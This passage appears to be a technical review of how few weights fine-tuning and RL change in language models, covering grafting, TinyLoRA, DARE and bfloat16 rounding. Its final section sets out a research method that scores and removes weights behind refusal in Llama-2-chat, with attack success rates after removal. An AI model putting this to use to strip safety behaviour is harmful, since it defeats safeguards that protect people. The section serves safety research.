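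√(pD) × 1/(gpD) = 1/(g√(pD))

and so grows as 1/√p. Training one weight in 10,000 means that each trained weight moves 10,000 times as far and the model as a whole ends up 100 times as far from where it started.

Steps this large would normally wreck a model, but they are safe here because far fewer weights move at once, so a step of a given size changes the output less. Xu and Zhang measured this as a flatter loss, and proved for linear regression that sparser masks allow larger steps and lead to solutions farther from the starting weights. On film reviews, the best learning rate for the largest model was 0.00001 when 10% of the weights could change. It rose tenfold with each tenfold cut in that share, reaching 0.1 at 0.001%, as their calculation predicts. Results at low learning rates also improved with longer training, so the small subsets had enough capacity but trained slowly.

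### Twenty random subsets for one task

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and on sorting names. They repeated the training with 20 masks, each selecting a different random 1% of the weights to train, and nearly all matched or beat training the whole model. This suggests that no one subset is special, because otherwise different random subsets should give very different results.

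The average overlap between two masks was about 0.005, as expected for random masks of this size. Since many nearly separate subsets worked, the skill doesn't have to go in any particular one of them.

Performance held up down to roughly 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that RL pushes the model in only a few directions that affect its output, about 44 in the case they measured, and that each direction is spread thinly over many weights. A random subset of more than 44 weights should then be able to imitate the full update. This may explain why many subsets work, but it doesn't explain why performance fell sharply at about 49,000 weights in the smaller model, which is far more than 44. Training also collapsed more often with sparse masks, so some failures may be due to instability rather than having too few weights to imitate the update.

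Some subsets work worse than others. Training a random 1% of the weights works better than training 1% taken only from the first layer or only from the last. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) split the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model by how much they contribute to the principal directions of their matrix, which are the directions along which the matrix amplifies its input most. RL on the principal half alone worked badly, but freezing the principal and large weights and training the others, roughly 70% of the total, closely reproduced full training. A random mask draws about equally from both halves, so it always includes plenty of useful weights.

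### TinyLoRA, step by step

Morris and colleagues' 13-number result comes from a method called TinyLoRA, which is closer to the random projections of 2020 than to a mask. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, truncated to its r strongest directions:

W ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions that W amplifies most, the columns of U are the output directions W maps them to, and Σ holds the amplification factors. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 for their main results and froze U, Σ and V.

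An earlier method, LoRA-XS, inserts a small r × r matrix R after Σ and trains its entries, four per weight matrix when r = 2. TinyLoRA builds R from fixed random matrices P_1 to P_u and trains only the amount of each:

W′ = W + U Σ (v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u) Vᵀ

Raising v_1 strengthens one fixed recombination of the matrix's main directions. To save still more, many matrices share the same v.

Qwen2.5-7B has seven such matrices in each of its 28 layers, or 196 in total, holding about 6.5 billion weights. If each matrix uses one trained number and there are only 13 such numbers, about 15 matrices share each one, so adjusting one changes about 500 million weights.

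### How much 13 numbers add

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 91% after training 13 numbers and 95% after training 120. Morris and colleagues compare these scores with 76% for the untrained model, which would make the gain from 13 numbers 15 points, but their other results contradict that baseline. Their results for harder mathematics list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-weight version at 76.0%. In that experiment, which trained the model on harder problems, training 13 numbers raised its GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points.

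The harder tests, which include competition problems, are better evidence because they leave more room for improvement. The averages below cover six benchmarks, including GSM8K.

| Model | Numbers trained | Untrained | After training | All weights trained | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
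| Qwen2.5-7B | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |

Training just 13 numbers seems to recover about two thirds of the gain from full training in the 7B model. The 3B model and a version of the 7B model already specialised in mathematics by its developers need more numbers. These comparisons may be slightly distorted by differences in set-up, because the untrained and fully trained scores come from earlier work by another team.

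Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the necessary knowledge and that training only has to change its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, which would leave less to learn.

### Reinforcement learning and example answers

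These results depend on RL. On GSM8K, training 13 numbers with SFT gave 83% and training 120 gave 84%, compared with 91% and 95% for RL. This gap of 8 to 11 points is the same whichever baseline is right, but SFT improved the model only if the baseline is 76%. If it is 88.2%, SFT made the model worse.

Morris and colleagues think that RL needs less capacity than SFT because its useful signal is small. If a program marks k answers to a problem right or wrong, it supplies at most k bits of information. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example answer, including wording irrelevant to solving the problem.

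A later experiment makes this explanation less convincing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a teacher by RL with ordinary LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on every token. This feedback carries much more information than a right-or-wrong mark, yet in mathematics the student earned about 10% higher rewards than with direct RL. Training on the model's own answers may be what helps, since both methods do this and ordinary SFT does not.

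The students, built on Qwen3.5-4B, kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, so tiny updates are not limited to mathematics. They also allow a useful guarantee. If C is the number of bits needed to write down the update and m the number of training problems, the main term in the possible loss of accuracy on new problems is roughly

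√(C log 2 / 2m)

The theoretical bound for sparse grafts gave no useful guarantee at realistic sizes. Here, C is small and m is in the hundreds of thousands or millions, and the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the untrained model's. The update is too small to have memorised its training problems.

For SFT, the number of trained values a task needs also depends on how the example answers are written. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with differently written solutions, and looked for the smallest LoRA update that reached a set training accuracy. Training on short explanations took 3.9 million trained values. Inserting eight irrelevant steps into the same explanations raised that to about 2 billion. Since only the solutions differed, intrinsic dimension depends partly on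 the training data and can't be treated as the size of a skill.

### Dropping most of the weight difference at random

Random selection also works after fine-tuning. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"). DARE takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, sets each entry to zero with probability p, multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), and adds the result to the original model. This amounts to a graft with a random mask and amplified values.

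To see why the rescaling helps, take one output of a layer. Fine-tuning changes it by Δh = Σ Δw_j x_j, where the x_j are the layer's inputs and the Δw_j are the weight changes. After DARE, the average value of each term is

(1 − p) × Δw_j x_j / (1 − p) + p × 0 = Δw_j x_j

so the average of the whole sum is still Δh. Without rescaling it would be (1 − p)Δh, and dropping 90% of the changes would leave a tenth of the effect.

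But that is an average over many random draws, and a model gets only one. The variance of the change in a single draw is

p/(1 − p) × Σ (Δw_j x_j)²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99. This noise does little harm if the weight changes are tiny compared with the pretrained weights and the useful part of Δh is the sum of thousands of terms with the same sign. DARE should therefore fail when p is very high or the changes are large.

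Dropping the weight changes made by fine-tuning can fail when too many are dropped or when the changes are large. Dropping 90% of them had little effect on models fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics or code. At 99%, the 70-billion-weight version of a mathematics model called WizardMath still performed well, but the 7-billion and 13-billion versions failed. To test large changes, Yu and colleagues used a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. The coding model's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping just 10% of the differences from Llama 2 cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

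Keeping the largest changes usually worked worse than keeping random ones and rescaling them. Keeping the largest changes and rescaling them was worse still. When the largest 30% were kept, the 7B mathematics model scored 46.7% on GSM8K without rescaling and 0.4% with it, presumably because the largest changes already make up much more than 30% of the total effect.

### What a sufficient subset says about location

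A pretrained model can evidently learn the same task through many different small sets of numbers, so, as with BitFit, success in training one subset is weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would have stored the skill there. This also applies to Panigrahi and colleagues' finding that training only the 8,500 or so positions in their learned mask nearly matched full fine-tuning on QNLI. Xu and Zhang's smallest model lost less than two points on average when they trained only about 12,500 random weights, so random positions in RoBERTa might have done nearly as well as the learned mask.

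This argument is weak against grafting, because grafting copies values that ordinary fine-tuning produced rather than training new ones. On QNLI, copying the learned subset worked far better than copying a random one of the same size, so the learned subset must contain something that most subsets of its size in that fine-tuned model lack.

However, the search for the mask is itself a form of training on the task. Recording which 8,500 of 85 million weights it selected takes about 125,000 bits, while TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take 208. With that much freedom, a search could assemble part of the skill from weight changes that had a different function in the fine-tuned model. The random grafts control for the size of the subset but not for the search. A stricter control would run the same search on the weight changes from fine-tuning on an unrelated task. If that also produced a good graft, the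 search would account for much of the original graft's performance.

Values from ordinary fine-tuning can also be redundant. DARE can usually recover the skill from either of two random tenths of a weight difference, including in RoBERTa-base, even though the two have an overlap of only about 5%. At 0.01% of the weights, random copying fails, so the choice of weights clearly matters. But a successful graft still doesn't show that the rest of the weight difference lacks the skill. One could test that by resetting the chosen weights of the fine-tuned model to their original values and seeing whether the skill disappears.

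## Counting the weights that training changed in released models

Grafting requires a search for the right mask. A cruder measurement only requires comparing the model's weights before and after a stage of training. The share of weights that are identical in both is called the update sparsity. If most weights are unchanged, whatever the model learned in that stage must come from changes to the others.

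Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for publicly released models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. RL or preference training left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. Even after about 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found the changed weights spread across the network, with a similar proportion of weights changed in almost every matrix. The exception was LayerNorm, whose weights hardly changed, whereas the masks found in RoBERTa had contained a disproportionate number of them. The changes also had at least 99% of the highest possible rank. This is not very surprising, because changes scattered over a large matrix nearly always have close to full rank, as in the example of the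 diagonal.

The difference between RL and SFT seems to come mostly from the training data. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers the model itself had written, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They explain that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Removing the penalty that keeps an RL-trained model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it and 69.8% with it).

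### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. With DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the score on a mathematics test was 72.2, compared with 69.8. They conjecture that this retraining produces nearly the same weights as full training. In the two experiments, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights matched.

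The design guarantees most of that agreement. The frozen weights match automatically because full training had also left them unchanged. In the released PRIME model, 77% of the weights were unchanged. If the retraining experiment froze the same share, the trained weights account for only 13.5 of the 90.5 percentage points, so about 59% of them matched.

All the weights match if one ignores differences of up to 0.0001, but this is a very loose standard. The learning rate was at most 0.0000005, so a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move that far. Many weights of the untrained model would probably pass too.

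The experiment also lacks a control with randomly chosen weights. Since Adewuyi and colleagues usually matched full training with a random 1% of the weights, success with a subset many times larger is weak evidence that the changed weights are special.

### How bfloat16 hides small changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared models stored in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. One bit holds the sign, eight set the scale and seven hold the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. It is 0.00012 between 1/64 and 1/32, and 0.0078 between 1 and 2.

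A weight of about 0.02 falls in the second range. Its nearest available values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, use a rule of thumb that a change to a weight w registers if it exceeds roughly

|w| / 256

A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so this takes about 26 steps in the same direction. For a weight that starts at 0.02002, the exact threshold is half the spacing between adjacent stored values, or 0.00006, which takes about 20 steps. If the steps keep changing direction, the stored value may never change.

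If the training software keeps the weights only in bfloat16, rounding cancels each small step immediately, and the weight is still 0.02002 after a thousand of them. More often, the software keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing. The small steps add up in that copy, and the model computes with a version rounded to bfloat16.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights by RL on mathematics problems and compared the bfloat16 weights before and after each step. About 99% of the weights stayed the same, even though about 99% had received a non-zero gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues had concluded from a series of PRIME checkpoints that training never updated 72% of the weights. More likely, training produced updates for nearly all the weights, but most were too small to change their bfloat16 values.

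This follows from how Adam scales its steps. Under a steady gradient, large or small, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate η. A single step can change the stored value only if |w| is below 256η, which is 0.00077 at the learning rate that Miahi and Belilovsky used. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in their five models are larger than that in magnitude. The size of the weights and the learning rate are therefore enough to predict that nearly all weights will look unchanged after one step, whatever the model is learning.

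*AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar figure from a separate system, in which one RL step changed 1.12% of the weights of Qwen3-4B, spread over almost every matrix. Changes to about 1% of the weights per step can add up to a much larger share over a whole run because different weights cross a rounding boundary at different steps.

### A count that allows for rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* points out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged. The paper scales the tolerance to the size of the weight, so that a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical.

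By this stricter count, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in twelve models, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged in three. The fairest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, where RL left 68% unchanged and SFT left 19%. RL does change fewer weights than SFT, but more than the first counts suggested. In one model, over 3,000 steps of RL on a broad mix of tasks changed nearly two thirds of the weights.

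The choice of tolerance changes the count a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. The first four rows below come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who also list results for a tolerance of 0.00000001. In the last two rows, the looser count comes from *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and the stricter one from *The Path Not Taken*.

| Model | Training method | Unchanged, loose count | Unchanged, strict count |
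|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO (preference training) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO (preference training) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO (RL) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO (RL) | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | GRPO (RL) | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | GRPO (RL) | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Even the strict count depends on the storage format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) considered whether sparse weight changes might explain why RL makes models forget less than SFT does. When they repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically but the changes were no longer sparse. They also found full-rank changes after every training method they tried, so rank does not separate RL from SFT either. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes how nearly all the float32 weights can change while about 99% of the bfloat16 weights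 the trainer sends out stay the same.

Raising the learning rate has a similar effect to adding precision. In *The Path Not Taken*, higher learning rates made most of the sparsity disappear, because more of the steps were large enough to change the stored weights. But developers can't raise the rate very far. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable above about 0.000005. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the best learning rate is higher when training directly in bfloat16, because it has to make up for the steps lost to rounding.

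The float32 result means that RL changes nearly all weights by very small amounts, and bfloat16 stores only some of these changes. RL therefore has no general tendency to leave most weights unchanged. The sparse models are still interesting, because if the float32 and bfloat16 versions perform equally well, the many tiny changes that rounding removes can't have been important for the task.

### The three-gate account

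*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding is only the last of three causes, which it calls gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. Because RL trains the model on its own answers, a step does not pull it towards unfamiliar text, and the new output probabilities stay close to the old ones. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, which for a small weight change Δ is approximately

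KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. If the divergence can't exceed K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ).

The second gate determines where the change goes. Pretraining has made the outputs far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Suppose K is 0.5, and two directions have sensitivities of 100 and 1. The weights can then move at most 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. RL should therefore change the model mostly in the less sensitive directions, away from the principal directions of each matrix. The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

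The main evidence for a preferred location is that separate runs change many of the same weights. The paper compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and RL methods. In one middle layer, each run changed about 60% of the weights, so independent random choices would give a Jaccard index of about 0.43 between two runs. The actual average was about 0.58, which means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in another, compared with 60% by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the matrices. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place.

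Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar pattern. When they altered only the random seed, 61% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance. For two models trained with different seeds, data and algorithms, 59% of the weights that changed in the first also changed in the second, compared with 23% by chance. Of the weights that changed in the second, 33% also changed in the first, compared with 13% by chance.

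*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding alone cannot produce this overlap, because the training software keeps its running averages and accumulated gradients in float32, so small steps are not simply lost. Something else must cause the larger changes to occur in the same places each time.

This reply is only partly convincing. Float32 preserves the small steps during training, but a weight in the released bfloat16 model shows a change only if its total movement was large compared with its size. All five runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights would be the easiest to change in every run. Suppose that half the weights in a matrix are small and change in 90% of runs, while the other half are large and change in 30%, and that the runs are otherwise independent. Each run then changes 60% of the weights, and the Jaccard index is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. That is about the overlap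 observed, even though only a weight's size affects its chance of changing in this example. The paper also found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict. A better baseline would choose random weights of matching sizes.

The paper also tested its second gate by intervention. It rewrote two layers of a 4-billion-weight model to compute exactly the same function with different numbers, by rotating the weights inside each attention head and, in one of the layers, also reordering the heads. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others. The paper takes this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the changes. However, the overlap should also fall under the rounding explanation, because rotation changes which weights are small. It also mixes each weight with others in the same head,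 so a given position in the matrix no longer has the same function.

Two other results support the second gate without relying on counts of positions. RL turned the principal directions of the weight matrices much less than SFT did, and training only the principal half of the weights worked badly. So RL probably favours some directions over others, but it is unclear how much of the overlap between runs this explains.

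### Whether runs agree in direction

Two runs can change the same weight but move it in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues checked for this because they wanted to merge models trained by RL. They compared two models trained further on mathematics from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%. The two sets overlapped in 11.5% of all weights, far more than the 3.3% expected by chance.

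The two runs changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. Of all the weights, 5.6% had moved in opposite directions, which is 49% of those that both runs had changed and about what chance would give. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was also close to 0 in nearly every layer.

This is easier to explain if the shared weights are mostly ones that are easy to change, and each run uses them differently. It is hard to explain if both runs store the same skill in them in the same way. The two runs may also have learned different ways of solving the problems, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

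A second pair of models gave the opposite result. Both started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, but one was trained on mathematics and the other on programming. The weights that changed in both models made up 18.5% of the total, and those that moved in opposite directions made up only 1.9%, so about 90% of the shared changes agreed in direction. Something other than the subject, perhaps the training recipe, must affect whether two runs agree.

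Merging worked badly for both pairs. The two mathematics models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on a set of competition problems, but averaging their weights gave 63.0%, well below the 71.5% of the model they had started from. Averaging cancels opposed changes and shrinks all the others, which could explain a smaller improvement but not a loss. Averaging the mathematics and programming models gave 15.2% on a programming test where the originals had scored 32.9% and 36.6%, even though their changes mostly agreed. Conflicting directions therefore can't be the whole reason merging fails. Wu and colleagues also found that the averaged RL models had unusual activations, which can't be detected by counting changed weights.

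### What the count says about where a skill lies

Copying every changed weight into the original model reproduces the trained model exactly, so the changed weights are always sufficient for whatever the training taught. If 80% of the weights are unchanged, counting narrows the skill down to a fifth of the network, which is 2,000 times the share that was enough in the RoBERTa grafts. Counting the changed weights from the same run in float32 would hardly narrow it down at all, although the model would have learned the same thing.

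A high count is not evidence that a skill is spread out, either. SFT changes nearly all the weights, yet DARE could usually discard 90% of the changes at random with little effect. A count weighs large and barely visible changes equally, and includes changes that do nothing for the skill. It also leaves out unchanged weights that the skill may depend on.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tried to predict before training which weights would be useful. For each weight they estimated the Fisher information F_i, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's own answers. They proved that the expected gradient g_i satisfies

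|g_i| ≤ A × √F_i

where A depends on the training method. In RL, it is larger when rewards vary more between answers. A weight to which the model's answers are insensitive therefore receives only a small gradient.

This may explain why training on the model's own answers has such small effects. After "She drank a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A weight that makes both more likely by the same amount hardly affects the choice between them, so its Fisher information is low. But the bound applies to gradients, and Adam largely removes differences in gradient size, so a weight with a small gradient may still change a lot.

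Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. They then ran RL on only the most sensitive weights. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% recovered 99%. Random subsets of the same sizes did clearly worse. Some of that gap may come from the learning rate, because small random subsets need much larger steps.

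The same sensitivity measure had worked poorly for choosing which fine-tuned weights to transplant in RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues note that the useful subset may not be the only one. Their result suggests that a model can learn most of a task by changing far fewer weights than RL visibly changes, but it does not suggest that the other changes in an ordinary run are unimportant.

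## Removing the weights behind refusal

Grafting tests whether a few weights are enough for a skill. Wei and colleagues instead tested whether refusal depends on a few weights by removing them from a finished chat model and checking whether it still refused. They looked for the smallest set of weights that matter only for refusing.

Llama-2-7B-chat has more than six billion weights, too many to test one at a time, so Wei and colleagues scored every weight with formulas developed for pruning. Engineers normally delete the lowest-scoring weights to make a model smaller, but Wei and colleagues were interested in the highest-scoring ones.

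### The SNIP score

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, devised a score for pruning a network before training it. For a weight w and a loss L, the score is

|w × ∂L/∂w|

The slope ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as the weight w rises. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so the loss should change by about −w × ∂L/∂w. This is the same calculation as for a graft, slope times distance, except that the weight moves to zero instead of to its fine-tuned value.

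Suppose weight A is 0.5 with a slope of 0.02, and weight B is 0.1 with a slope of −0.4. Removing A changes the loss by about −0.01, and removing B changes it by about +0.04. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.04, so B counts as four times as important as A, although it is a fifth of A's size.

Wei and colleagues scored weights for refusal using the loss on refusals of harmful requests, and averaged each weight's score over many examples. The score has no sign, so weight A gets a positive score even though removing it would lower this loss and make the refusal slightly more likely. A high score therefore shows that a weight influences refusal, but not in which direction.

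The score is also only an estimate. As *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains, it approximates the effect of removing a weight completely by measuring sensitivity to a small change. This approximation can fail when a network has redundancy. In the invented network where either of two hidden units can trigger a refusal, slightly weakening one changes nothing, so both weights would score zero.

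### The Wanda score

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

|w| × √(Σ x²)

The sum is over the input's value x at each token of some sample text. Suppose weight A is 0.1 and its input is 12 at one token and 16 at another, while weight B is 0.5 and its input is 0.6 and 0.8 at the same two tokens. The input sizes are 20 and 1, so A scores 2 and B scores 0.5. Pruning by weight size alone would delete A, even though A contributes four times as much to the output.

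Such differences are common in large models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the weights in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 59.7% to 56.2%. Deleting the smallest half instead lowered it to 51.1%.

Wanda scores weights without computing a loss or its gradients. It estimates how much one layer's output would change if a weight were removed, whether or not that output has anything to do with refusing. To connect the scores to refusal, Wei and colleagues counted only the inputs the layer receives while the model is processing its reply. SNIP did slightly better in their early tests, so they used it for the main experiment.

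With both scores, they ranked each weight only against the other weights in its row of the matrix, which all feed the same output. Every row therefore contributes the same number of top-scoring weights, even if it has little to do with refusal. This spreads the selection across the whole network by design and may make the set larger than it needs to be.

### Why removing the top-scoring weights is not enough

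When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing. But its average accuracy on the six ordinary tasks also fell from 58% to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Three of the tasks have two answer options and three have four, so guessing would average about 37.5%.

This happens because the weights a model needs to understand a request and write a grammatical reply score highly on refusals as well as on everything else. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing these weights can stop the model writing correct sentences, in which case it neither refuses a request for help with fraud nor provides that help.

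They therefore scored every weight a second time, on ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then took the top safety weights and left out those that also ranked near the top for ordinary tasks:

removed weights = top safety weights − top utility weights

Suppose four weights have safety scores of 9, 8, 2 and 1, and utility scores of 10, 1, 7 and 2. The top half for safety is the first two weights, and the top half for utility is the first and third. Only the second weight is in the top half for safety but not for utility, so it is the only one to remove. In the 7B model, about half of the top safety weights were excluded from removal because they were also top utility weights, far more than expected by chance.

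### The result for Llama 2

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public test set. Wei and colleagues used 420 of them, paired with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-chat, to score the weights, and kept the other 100 for testing. They tested both the 7B and 13B chat models.

They measured attack success in three ways. The first test is normal use, in which the model gets its usual system prompt, an opening instruction that includes safety guidance. The other two tests leave out this prompt. One adds text designed to defeat refusals, and the other draws five answers to each request and counts a success if any of them passes. The table gives two of the better results for each model.

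| Model | Weights removed | Attack success, normal use | With adversarial text | With five answers | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 7B | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| 13B | 0.72% | 18% | 91% | 87% | 60% |
| 13B | 2.15% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 53% |

Removing less than 3% of the weights almost eliminated refusals, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Scoring the weights on only the opening words of each refusal worked about as well as scoring them on the whole reply. This suggests these weights mostly affect how the model begins its answer.

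The loss of ability is larger than it looks, because guessing alone would score 37.5%. The 7B model fell from 20.5 points above that level to 13.5 points above it, losing about a third of its ability. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of the base model, about twenty times as many, it lost only 3.5 points on a similar set of tasks. The set difference avoids the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, but many of the weights it removes are clearly still useful.

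The 2.41% comes to roughly 150 million weights in the 7B model, whereas the RoBERTa grafts used fewer than 8,500.

The results with less than 1% of the weights removed are in some ways more convincing, because accuracy hardly changed. The 7B model still refused 94% of harmful requests in normal use, so it could evidently still write coherent text, but its safety failed under attack. Pruning doesn't fully explain this failure, because the original 7B model was already somewhat vulnerable to the adversarial text. The original 13B model resisted that text every time, so the rise in its attack success rate to 91% is a clear effect of pruning.

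The five-answer test also makes a moderate weakness look severe. If each answer independently has a probability p of passing, the probability that at least one of five passes is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A result of 89% needs a p of only about 36%.

Wei and colleagues don't report the natural control for their main experiment, which is to remove the same number of weights at random. In a related test, removing a random 10% of the weights pushed accuracy below 50% and noticeably weakened safety, so general damage can reduce refusals too. Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores instead left accuracy much more stable and made the 7B model slightly harder to attack, so the scores do contain information about which weights matter. In the 13B model, however, removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made safety worse.

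The test requests were probably similar to those used for scoring, because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a reduced set of 50 requests for this reason. The split into 420 and 100 requests therefore does little to show that the same weights matter for other kinds of harmful requests.

### Attention heads that detect harm

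Wei and colleagues compared their method with probing, a common way to find out what information part of a network contains. They recorded the output of each attention head in the 7B model on 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions. For each head, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell the two kinds of instruction apart.

Probes on about half of the 1,024 heads classified more than 95% of new instructions correctly, and even the worst head's probe got 78% right. But removing the heads with the best probes worked less well than the set difference, with fewer attacks succeeding at any given level of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

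A probe shows that information is present in a head's output, but not whether the model uses it. Harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe could tell them apart accurately using a head that only detects words about crime and plays no part in refusal.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the top safety weights and the top utility weights overlap in each matrix. The overlap was lower in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks, and an analysis of low-rank parts of the matrices showed the same difference. They conclude that MLP blocks separate safety from general ability more clearly. This is plausible, but both rankings use SNIP scores, which are multiplied by the size of the weight, so an unusually large weight tends to rank high in both. Attention matrices with a few very large weights would therefore show more overlap regardless of what those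 weights do.

### Super weights

Some weights are necessary for refusal only because the model needs them for everything it does. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

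Super weights are in the output matrices of MLP blocks, usually in an early layer. According to Apple, where the work was done, a super weight creates one enormous activation that stays in the residual stream through all later layers, whatever the input. It also lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", so removing it makes those words much more likely and meaningful words less likely. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight damage.

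Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the largest weights, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, but they can't be identified by size alone.

They also tried to teach OLMo-1B, a small open model, to answer science questions by training only its largest weights, which they treated as its super weights. Its accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64%. Weights that are vital to a model can therefore be poor choices for teaching it something new.

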